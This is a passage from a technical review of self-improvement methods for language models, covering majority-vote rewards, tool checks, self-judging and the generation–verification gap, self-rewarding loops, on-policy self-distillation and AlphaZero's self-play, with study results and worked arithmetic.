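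This raises the competence a model needs to earn positive rewards, and it doesn't protect against a wrong answer with 60% of the votes. The method makes up for some of the lost signal by penalising answers that are both rare and uncertain. With these penalties, Qwen2.5-3B reached 8.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 2.6% for TTRL. Without them, it reached only 1.2%, below its starting score of 1.9%. On Minerva, a set of science problems, the same model did slightly worse with this method than with TTRL. Yan and colleagues think this is because its answers were so scattered that it rarely earned a positive reward.

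Of these remedies, only tool checks can make a correct minority answer win. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model turns each attempt into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the attempt's answer, that attempt counts as five votes instead of one. Suppose the checker passes half of the correct attempts and a quarter of the wrong ones. In the case with 25% correct and 30% on the leading wrong answer, the weighted totals are

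correct: 25 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 75

leading wrong answer: 30 × (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 60

The correct answer now wins the vote, and would win with any share above 20%. The checks therefore lower the share it needs, even when the checker makes many mistakes, as long as the checker passes correct attempts more often than attempts that give the most common wrong answer.

Adding tool checks to TTRL improved results in all 15 of Liao and colleagues' comparisons, though several of the gains were no larger than the variation between runs. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 with tool checks and 15.8% without them. It scored 16.7% when it did its own checking instead of relying on a separate coding model. The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, where a model translated each solution into formal constraints for a logic solver. Majority voting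 lowered accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while tool checks raised it to 78.5%.

These checks require a different skill, because some model must turn an attempt into a program that tests it. When the checker had only 0.5 billion parameters, the labels were less stable than those from a plain vote.

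## The model as judge of its own answers

A model can judge whether its own answers are right. If it judges well, training can reinforce a correct answer that turns up only once in fifty attempts, which would usually lose a vote. This method needs no answer key or second model, but it relies on checking being easier than solving. Researchers can test whether that is true of a given model and task before training.

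### What a judge adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a formal definition of the generation–verification gap, the accuracy that a judge's filtering adds before any training. The judge can be the model that wrote the answers or a different one. In the simplest case,

gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a share a of the answers to one question is correct, and the judge accepts a share q of all the answers. The odds rule for filters then gives

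gap = a × (1 − a) × J / q

The gap has the same sign as J. It is zero when a is 0 or 1, since no filter can improve a set of answers that are all wrong or all right.

A model that already scores 99% can't have a gap of more than one point, however well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides each question's gap by the room left for improvement and averages the results over all questions. For one question,

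relative gap = gap / (1 − a) = a × J / q

A judge that accepts 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones produces these values:

| Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 points | 3.8% |
| 50% | 8.3 points | 16.7% |
| 80% | 4.8 points | 24.2% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, but the relative gap grows sixfold as the answers improve, so a rising relative gap doesn't prove that the judge is better.

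A positive gap improves the model only if the model learns to reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. Training can also raise scores for unrelated reasons, for example by teaching the model the answer format the test expects. Measuring the gap before training excludes these unrelated gains.

### Larger models have larger relative gaps

Song and colleagues measured the gap on GSM8K for 21 models that had received only their initial training on text, with no later tuning to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 128 times and judged each answer once, in one of four ways:

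- In multiple-choice judging, the score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect".
- In a written verdict, the model gives a short justification and then calls the answer correct or incorrect.
- In a written score, it gives a justification and a mark from 1 to 10.
- In a tournament, it compares answers in pairs, and the winners go through to the next round.

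The Qwen-1.5 family had the most sizes:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score | Gap, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% | −1.4 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% | 2.7 |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% | 4.6 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 7.4 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% | −5.6 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% | −2.0 |
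| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% | 4.8 |

With written scores, the relative gap tends to rise with the amount of computation used in the initial training. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of percentage points. They describe the rise as monotonic, although the gap falls slightly between 4 and 7 billion parameters here. The rate of increase differs between model families, and the absolute gap shows no clear trend. When they repeated the test on models tuned to follow instructions, two of the three families showed no steady rise.

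Some of the rise follows arithmetically from larger models giving better answers. Song and colleagues found better evidence that judging itself improves by pairing generators and judges of different sizes from the same model family. The gap grew when they used a larger judge with the same generator, and shrank when they used a larger generator with the same judge, presumably because a larger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. Both effects apply as a model that judges its own answers gets larger.

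*Mind the Gap* is best known for concluding that small models can't improve themselves. Song and colleagues write that the gap is zero or negative under nearly all judging methods for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Their detailed results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which had a negative gap in six of eight settings. Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap in seven of the eight, reaching 4.6 points with multiple-choice judging, and Llama-2 7B had no negative gaps. Written judgements added less than one point for either of these two models. Perhaps they could partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones but could not write a useful critique. But multiple-choice judging is erratic, and it made the answers of two much larger Qwen-1.5 models worse.

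### Trivia and sudoku

How much a model gains from judging its own answers also depends on the task. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, Qwen-2 models of different sizes answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, but judging added less than a percentage point at every size. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models are better at judging answers than producing them only at some stages of learning. The researchers trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. All the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. For a while, a model could judge proposed answers well above chance while hardly ever giving the right one itself. The gap usually closed with more training,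 but it reopened when the models were trained on unrelated facts, because recall faded faster than recognition.

These results don't directly contradict the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested models on answers that someone else had proposed, whereas a self-training loop needs a model to reject its own mistakes, which it is already prone to accept. They also found a kind of error that would give such a loop false feedback. After they changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct.

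Sudoku should suit self-judgement, because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 puzzles on a 4×4 grid and let them reason in writing both when solving and when checking.

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

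Filtering answers by the model's own judgment nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't help the others. Their low accuracy explains part of this difference, since a filter can add little when so few answers are right, but it doesn't explain all of it. The largest model's filter multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.6, and an equally good filter would have raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by roughly five points.

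Being large was not enough to give a model a positive gap, either. Llama-3.1 70B had a gap of 5.5 points, but the gaps for Llama-3 70B and Llama-2 70B were slightly negative. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' initial training data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of anyone checking a sudoku. If so, a model has to learn to check each kind of problem, even when the check is simple.

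### The gap closes within a few rounds

Song and colleagues also ran the full loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using written verdicts. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. When they tried multiple-choice judging on the smallest model, the gap closed after one round.

In the first round, the two smaller models gained more accuracy than the gap allowed for, because they also learned the required answer format. Over the rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model became less likely to produce even one correct answer in many attempts. This also happened when the 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers, but not when answers were checked against an answer key. Song and colleagues infer that imperfect judges let the model settle on wrong answers to some questions.

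### Knights and knaves

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared self-judgement with true labels on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which the solver must work out who lies and who tells the truth. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, all tuned to follow instructions. They trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

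Each model wrote eight solutions per puzzle and judged each one 16 times. A solution counted as good if a set share of the verdicts were "correct", and as bad if the same share were "incorrect". The researchers discarded the rest, paired good solutions with bad ones and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. They also tried a version in which the model criticised and rewrote its solution for up to four rounds, and each pair consisted of a solution the model had rejected and the rewrite it accepted.

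| Source of the training signal | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Own verdicts, 50% agreement | 5.7% | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Own verdicts, 60% agreement | 5.6% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Own verdicts, 70% agreement | 6.5% | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| Own verdicts, 80% agreement | 8.4% | 39.7% | 47.5% |
| Own verdicts with revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
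| True labels | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

The smallest model got worse with all but the strictest filter, and its best result was barely above its starting point. The middle-sized model improved with every filter. With revision, the largest model came within a point of the result with true labels. Revision helps only if it corrects more solutions than it spoils. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4-billion-parameter model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 right ones. For the smallest model, the two numbers were nearly equal.

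### Is 30% accuracy the threshold?

Qi and colleagues conclude that a base model needs an accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its own judgements help more than they harm. The evidence for that figure is thin, because one model at 7.8% didn't benefit and one at 31.0% did, and any threshold between those values would fit equally well. Both accuracies are also averages over all the test puzzles. On puzzles with two or three people, the only kind used in training, the two models started at 20.9% and 62.0%.

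A fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, suggests that the threshold, if there is one, is lower. Its accuracy rose from 17.3% to 19.4% using its own verdicts. The gain is small, and another measurement in the same paper put the starting accuracy at 18.1%, but the model did not get worse.

The last row of the table suggests that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. With true labels, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 12.5%, and from 20.9% to 32.6% on the easier puzzles. It was therefore producing enough correct solutions to learn from, but it could not identify them.

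Qi and colleagues tested the judges on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 52% of the correct ones and 42% of the incorrect ones, so J was 0.10. The smallest model accepted 32% and 30%, for a J of 0.02. At these rates, the larger model would put the right solution first in about 60% of pairs that contain one right and one wrong solution, and the smallest model in about 52%. If the rates are accurate, the larger model gained nearly ten points from pairs of which about four in ten were in the wrong order. With so few solutions, though, the sampling error on each J is about 0.1, too large to establish a difference between the two models.

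One round of training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's J to 0.44, although the model had trained only on solutions, not on verdicts. By contrast, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems did not make it better at checking its solutions, while training it to check them did make it better at solving. A developer therefore can't assume that training on solutions alone will improve a model's judging.

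### Teaching a model to judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to train answering and judging together. The researchers started with Llama 2 70B and 3,200 good answers written by people, covering general requests rather than problems with a single right answer. They added 1,630 examples of judging, in which a model explains an answer's strengths and scores it out of five. A version of the model trained only on the human-written answers produced these judgements, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers as human raters had.

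The researchers count the training on both sets of human data as the first of three iterations. The other two were rounds of self-training. In each round, the model generated four answers to each of several thousand new requests and scored every answer three times. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the best answer to each request with the worst, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

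| | Agreement with human rankings | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 65.1% | not given |
| With judging examples (iteration 1) | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| Iteration 2 | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| Iteration 3 | 81.7% | 20.4% |

Both skills improved, so each round's judge was slightly better than the last. But 13.6 of the 16.6 points of improvement in judging came from the examples based on human rankings. When Yuan and colleagues ran the loop without those examples, the model gave nearly every answer a four, which left few pairs to train on, and it improved much less. The model's judging also depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Before it had seen any judging examples, it agreed with people on 65.1% of comparisons under one set of instructions and 26.6% under another.

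GPT-4 picked the winners in the table, and language models tend to rate longer answers higher. The average length of the model's answers more than doubled between the first and third iterations, so some of the gain may be due to length. The researchers also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 requests. But accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds of self-training.

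### A theory that rewards confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of such loops. In the theory, a model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer, which is simpler than the written marks that Llama 2 gave itself. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) ranks confidence signals of this kind as the least reliable verifiers, below written judgements and far below programs that check formal proofs.

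Fu and colleagues describe the base model by a number κ (kappa), the average over all questions of

1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer)

If the most likely answer to every question has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of 0.08%, and κ is about 1,250. A round fails on a question if the model still gives its favourite answer a probability of 50% or less. Fu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the share of failures after one round is at least about

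√(κ × log(number of models that training could produce) / n)

where n is the number of training examples. A hesitant model therefore needs many examples to become decisive in a single round.

For T rounds they prove an upper limit on failures. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it is

(1/√n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives its most probable answer on any question in any round. The second term in the brackets contains the base model's κ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor base model.

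That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. Because c covers every round, including the start, κ cannot exceed 1/c. The fading term is therefore never larger than the one that remains, so extra rounds can at most halve the limit. A low-confidence base model also has a low c, which keeps the first term high.

The theory also defines success as confidence, not correctness, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer counts as a success. In single-problem runs, He and colleagues showed that a confidence reward can cause this.

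### A judge with 0.6 billion parameters

If small models were simply too weak to judge themselves, *Self-Verified Distillation* should have failed on its smallest model. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, trained three Qwen3 models on their own solutions to questions in mathematics, science and programming, with no answer key, stronger model or tool. Each model wrote eight solutions per question and put each one through three checks:

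1. The model reads only the solution, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real question.
2. It looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic.
3. It decides whether the solution is complete and correct.

The model repeated each check five times, and a solution entered the training data only if all 15 verdicts were favourable.

A weak judge can be made into a strong filter by asking it for several verdicts on each solution and keeping only the solutions for which every verdict is favourable. Suppose that the judge approves 90% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones. If its verdicts were independent, 21% of correct solutions and 0.5% of wrong ones would get 15 favourable verdicts in a row. J, the difference between the two rates, would still be 0.2, but the filter would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by 43, compared with 1.3 for a single verdict.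 Real verdicts are not independent, however. Song and colleagues found that larger Qwen-1.5 models usually gave the same verdict each time they judged the same answer, so repeating the question may add little.

Asking the model different questions about an answer may help more than repeating the same one. In tests with the 4-billion-parameter model, the three checks raised scores on two mathematics competitions by an average of 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 for a single check of correctness repeated five times. The full procedure used three times as many verdicts, which may account for part of its lead. Song and colleagues had seen a similar effect with Qwen-2 72B, where the best single method of judging gave a gap of 2.5 points and requiring an answer to pass three methods gave 3.7.

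All three models improved on nearly every test:

| Test | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 9.7% → 12.7% | 59.3% → 69.3% | 62.0% → 64.7% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% → 10.0% | 39.3% → 46.0% | 42.3% → 48.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 16.7% → 26.4% | 50.8% → 60.4% | 61.1% → 63.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 12.3% → 11.4% | 8.5% → 10.0% | 8.7% → 12.0% |
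| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 9.0% → 11.3% | 45.1% → 49.0% | 38.6% → 42.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 10.1% → 11.9% | 37.5% → 41.9% | 32.4% → 38.2% |

The smallest model improved despite starting below 17% on every test, which counts against a general threshold of 30%. However, it may have solved a larger share of the training questions. Its largest gain, on the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, only took it from below chance to about chance, probably because it gave a usable answer more often. Its other gains were about two to three points.

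Lee and Liang also used the checks without training, to choose among eight solutions to each test problem. This comes close to measuring the generation–verification gap directly. The smallest model's score rose by 1.0 point on AIME and 2.6 on HMMT, which suggests that its judgements contained some information about which solutions were correct. Training raised the scores by more, 3.0 and 3.3 points. The extra gain may have come from removing unfinished solutions before judging, which would teach the model to finish its answers. On the programming tests, the 4-billion-parameter model got worse when trained on its own unchecked solutions, but Lee and Liang don't report that comparison for the smallest model.

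Qwen3-0.6B is almost the same size as the Qwen-1.5 model whose judgements were useless on GSM8K. But Qwen3-0.6B had been trained further after its initial training on text, and it could write up to 32,768 tokens before giving a verdict, while Song and colleagues allowed 512.

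## Learning from the model's own answers given extra information

A model judging its own answers can use only what it already knows. Other methods give it extra information, such as an error message or a worked solution, and then train it to do as well without that help. They descend from STaR's rationalization, in which the model reasoned towards an answer it had been shown, but they also let the model learn from its failed attempts.

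### One model, with and without help

Researchers call this approach on-policy self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities, and "on-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in its current state. Each step has three parts:

1. The model answers a question without help.
2. A copy of the model reads the question, the extra information and the answer that the model has just written. The copy writes nothing, but at every token it gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
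3. Training moves the model's probabilities at each token towards those of the informed copy.

Three papers proposed versions of this in January 2026. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gave the copy an expert's response to the same question. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave it a worked solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gave it error messages and, where available, one of the model's own successful attempts. This last version is called SDPO.

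Suppose that a model has to write a program that averages a list of numbers. It writes a single line that divides the total by the number of items. A test with an empty list then fails with the message "division by zero". At the start of that line, the model had given a probability of 80% to "return" and 5% to "if", which would begin a check for an empty list. After reading the error message, the informed copy gives them 30% and 60%. The training signal for each possible token is

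signal = log(informed copy's probability / model's probability)

or about −1.0 for "return" and +2.5 for "if". Training therefore makes the check more likely, even though the model has never written one and no attempt has passed. Where the error message makes no difference to the next token, the signal is close to zero. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same score, and that score would be zero if the rest of the group had failed too.

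### What makes the informed copy a good teacher

The method assumes that the model can use the extra information well. Shenfeld and colleagues require that the model, when given this information, perform almost as well as possible on the task and keep its probabilities close to those it has without it. They tested both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on requests that require the right call to a software tool. The model got 42% right on its own and 100% when shown a demonstration. They read 50 of the answers it gave with a demonstration and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests that the model wasn't merely copying. Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations shifted the model's probabilities almost twice as far as showing it a demonstration did.

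Solving the problem is not quite the same as teaching it, however. Shenfeld and colleagues show that this training amounts to reinforcement learning in which the reward r for an answer is the sum of the signals for its tokens. If training could adjust the probability of each answer separately, the success rate p would change in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (average r of correct answers − average r of wrong answers)

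The difference in the last bracket plays the same role as J does for a filter. The model improves if the extra information raises the probability of its correct answers more than that of its wrong ones. An informed copy that solves every problem can still fail to meet this condition, for example if it favours any answer worded like the solution it has read.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested solving and teaching separately on three Qwen3 models. They first gave each model problems it had failed 12 times, then had it continue attempts that already contained an error. Finally, they compared how often the continuations favoured by the unaided model and those favoured by the informed copy led to a correct solution.

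| | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems solved, without and with the solution | 2.9% → 40.5% | 1.1% → 64.2% | 0.0% → 58.6% |
| Recovery from an error, without and with the solution | 48.5% → 74.5% | 66.0% → 88.5% | 63.0% → 88.5% |
| Success after the unaided model's choice and the informed copy's choice | 57.4% → 63.1% | 73.7% → 74.3% | 80.5% → 79.3% |

Seeing the solution made every model far better at solving the problem, but it reliably helped only the smallest model choose better continuations. It also did little to help the models spot mistakes. When Qiu and Agarwal asked the copies given the full solution whether a partial solution was correct so far, the copies flagged between 13% and 25.5% of the partial solutions that contained an error.

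Conversely, an informed copy can help even when it can't solve the problem itself. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 19 hard programming questions, one at a time. On 15 of them, the informed copy's initial success rate was zero. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a working program within 2,750 attempts in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. A model can therefore learn from error messages before its first success, because the messages differ between failures that all earn the same reward. However, repeated sampling was faster on seven of the 19 questions, and the researchers had left out questions that none of their methods solved.

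### Where larger models pull ahead

Two of the founding papers tested their methods on models of different sizes. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using undergraduate chemistry questions. Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems.

| Model | Compared with | Result for self-distillation |
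|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Fine-tuning | Behind |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | Ahead by 4 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fine-tuning | Ahead by 7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | Behind |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | Ahead |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GRPO | Slightly ahead |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | Ahead by 7.6 points |

Both groups attribute the trend to larger models being better at learning from what they read in a prompt. In Hübotter and colleagues' results, SDPO fell behind on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters but not on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, so the crossing point does not correspond to a fixed number of parameters. The smallest Qwen3 model still gave weak guidance. On that model, a mixture of nine parts GRPO to one part SDPO did much better than SDPO alone, but on the 8-billion-parameter model the mixture did slightly worse.

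These crossings show which of two methods works better, not whether a model got worse. For example, if self-distillation takes a model from 30% to 40% and fine-tuning takes it from 30% to 45%, self-distillation is the weaker method but still improves the model. To find a size below which self-distillation makes models worse, researchers would have to compare each trained model with the same model before training.

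Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, report that comparison for Zhao and colleagues' method on three mathematics competitions. With the full solution as extra information, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35.9% to 43.9%, the 4-billion model's from 60.3% to 63.4%, and the 8-billion model's from 62.1% to 66.7%. The smallest model gained the most. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers took the best of eight saved versions of each trained model on each test but evaluated the starting model only once.

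Tian and colleagues also varied what the informed copy could read. For the two larger models, a hint of about 20 words, such as the type of problem, worked slightly better than the full solution, and the final answer alone worked about as well. For the smallest model, the full solution was 1.8 points better than the answer alone in a single run. This fits the idea that a weaker model needs to see more of the working, but the difference is small.

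### Training that removes doubt

Learning from a highly competent informed copy can also make a model worse. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used SDPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, on about 14,000 mathematics problems. Its score on AIME 2024, which it had not trained on, fell by about 40% from its initial 54.7%. Training with GRPO instead raised the score slightly.

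Kim and colleagues trace the loss to fewer uses of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", which often come just before a model reconsiders a step. On 100 problems of moderate difficulty, the model solved 30% without help, using about 13,000 tokens and 183 such words per answer. After reading a full solution, it solved 98%, using about 1,900 tokens and nine such words per answer. A model that has read the solution rarely needs to reconsider a step. Training it to write the same way without the solution makes it stop checking steps that may be wrong.

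Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the answers unaided, and to 20.2% when it had written them after reading the solution. Checking the answers for correctness would not have distinguished the two sets. In the second experiment, the researchers ran GRPO with a penalty on words that express doubt. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO.

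The harm depended on how varied the training problems were. With 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score began to lag behind GRPO's. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions on which self-distillation had done well are of only six types. A model can learn six procedures and apply them without reconsidering its steps, but it still needs to reconsider them on unfamiliar problems.

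Repeated rounds can make this worse. When Kim and colleagues slowly updated the informed copy to match the model being trained, answers shortened faster and accuracy fell further than with a frozen copy. The model and the informed copy each became more confident by learning from the other. However, Hübotter and colleagues had found a small benefit from slow updates on their programming problems.

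### Gains on familiar problems

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, argue that the extra information contributes little to most of the reported gains. They noticed that Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems, holding back only half of each problem's test cases. They repeated the experiment with half of the problems set aside. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps.

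| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The models learned to solve the training problems properly, since their programs passed tests the models had not seen, but this didn't help with other problems. For the Qwen models, SDPO led GRPO on the training problems at 80 steps, the point at which Hübotter and colleagues had compared the two, but GRPO overtook it after about 160. On science questions, the two methods reached similar accuracy in the subject used for training. However, training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on one science subject lowered its average score on the other subjects and on tool use by 7 to 17 points.

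Adhinarta and colleagues found a different explanation for the results of Zhao and colleagues' method. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues had turned it on for the informed copy and off for the model in training, so the copy had two advantages, the extra information and the thinking mode. Adhinarta and colleagues separated the effects of the two on Qwen3-8B, which averaged 19.3% on three mathematics competitions with thinking off.

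| What the copy read | Copy's thinking mode on | Copy's thinking mode off |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| A different problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The thinking mode accounts for essentially all the improvement, and the model did best when the copy saw no solution. After training, the models' answers were about three to six times longer, and many contained a stray end-of-thinking marker. The models had learned to think at length with the mode off, which they could already do with it on. Qiu and Agarwal independently found that copies without the solution taught as well as copies with it, or better. Shrestha and Tessier (*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, 2026) likewise found no consistent benefit from a correct solution across Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

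Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, interpret similar evidence more favourably. They gave solutions written by a larger model to the copy and found that it mattered little whether the final answers were right. In their view, the model benefits from the larger model's reasoning even when the answer is wrong. But without a comparison against giving the copy no solution, the result could also mean that the solutions had little effect on it.

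Adhinarta and colleagues also estimated whether the first small step of training would raise accuracy on new problems. The estimate was negative for all 24 versions of Zhao and colleagues' method that they tried on Qwen3 models. But several of those versions later raised scores substantially, so the estimate is a poor predictor of the result of a full training run.

### What is left of the size trend

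If these critics are right, the trend on programming problems shows only that larger models learn a small, repeated set of problems faster from feedback than from rewards. On new problems, SDPO did worse than GRPO at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. Adhinarta and colleagues did not repeat the programming test on smaller models, so nobody knows whether those would have fallen further behind GRPO.

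In mathematics, whether larger models gain more depends on whether they are tested with thinking on or off. With thinking off, turning on the copy's thinking mode added 7.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 28.9 at 14 billion. That difference reflects how much each model gains from thinking at length rather than how well it uses a solution. With thinking on, the smallest model again gained the most, as the best version of the method added 7.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and between 0.8 and 2.2 at the larger sizes.

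The trend Shenfeld and colleagues found holds up better because they tested on questions that the models had not trained on, and because Qwen2.5 models have no thinking mode to transfer. They also provide the clearest evidence that a model can absorb the extra information itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about natural disasters that happened after its original training data ended. It could answer none of them beforehand. Afterwards it answered 89% fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. With their method, it also correctly answered 98% of a further set of questions that depended on the same facts indirectly.

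But their size comparison covers three models and one narrow subject, the same chemistry questions that Kim and colleagues sort into six types. It suggests that larger models gain more from demonstrations than fine-tuning can give them. It doesn't identify a size below which self-distillation makes a model worse.

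## Self-play and problems the model sets itself

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the hardest case for the claim that a model needs some competence before it can learn from its own output, because it started without the knowledge that a language model gets from human text. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set its parameters at random and gave it only the rules of chess. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, and when fully trained it lost none of their 100 games. Separate copies learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in the same way. Training was fast partly because it used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games.

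### Why a random player can learn

AlphaZero plays both sides of every game. When a game ends, the rules determine whether it was a win, a draw or a loss, and training adjusts the network to predict such results better. The rules never make a mistake, so in the terms used for filters, J is 1 however well or badly the network plays.

The opponent is also exactly as weak as the learner. A game of Go has a winner whether the players are random or masters, so wins and losses are equally common at every level of play. Draws make chess results less informative, but some games still have a winner. A random player would lose every game to a champion and learn nothing from the results, as harsimony observed of beginners.

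AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, had a stricter rule for choosing the opponent. The best version so far generated all the games, and a new version replaced it only after winning 55% of the games in a test match. AlphaZero dropped the test and always played against its latest version.

AlphaZero never faced the zero-reward barrier. Its opponent was itself, and therefore always equally strong, so its success rate was about 50% from the first game. A hard mathematics problem doesn't get easier when the solver is weak, so a weak model may never earn a reward on it.

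### Expert iteration

The result of a game says little about which moves were good. AlphaZero got that information from search, in a method that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed independently and named expert iteration. They used the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Only one of them can succeed. A round has four steps:

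1. A fast neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself, and the program collects positions from these games.
2. A slow tree search, the expert, studies each position. It simulates 10,000 continuations and spends most of them on the moves that have been winning.
3. A new apprentice learns to give each move the share of simulations that the search gave it.
4. The new apprentice guides the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

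The first search needs no skill, because it can play random moves to the end of each game and count the wins. A move that leads to a win in 55% of these games is probably better than one that leads to a win in 48%.

The method works only if the search chooses better moves than the apprentice does unaided. Anthony and colleagues point out that this difference limits how much the apprentice can improve in a round, and that the quality of the imitation determines how much of that possible improvement it achieves. If there is no difference, the apprentice just copies itself. The generation–verification gap limits improvement in the same way when a language model trains on answers it has filtered itself.

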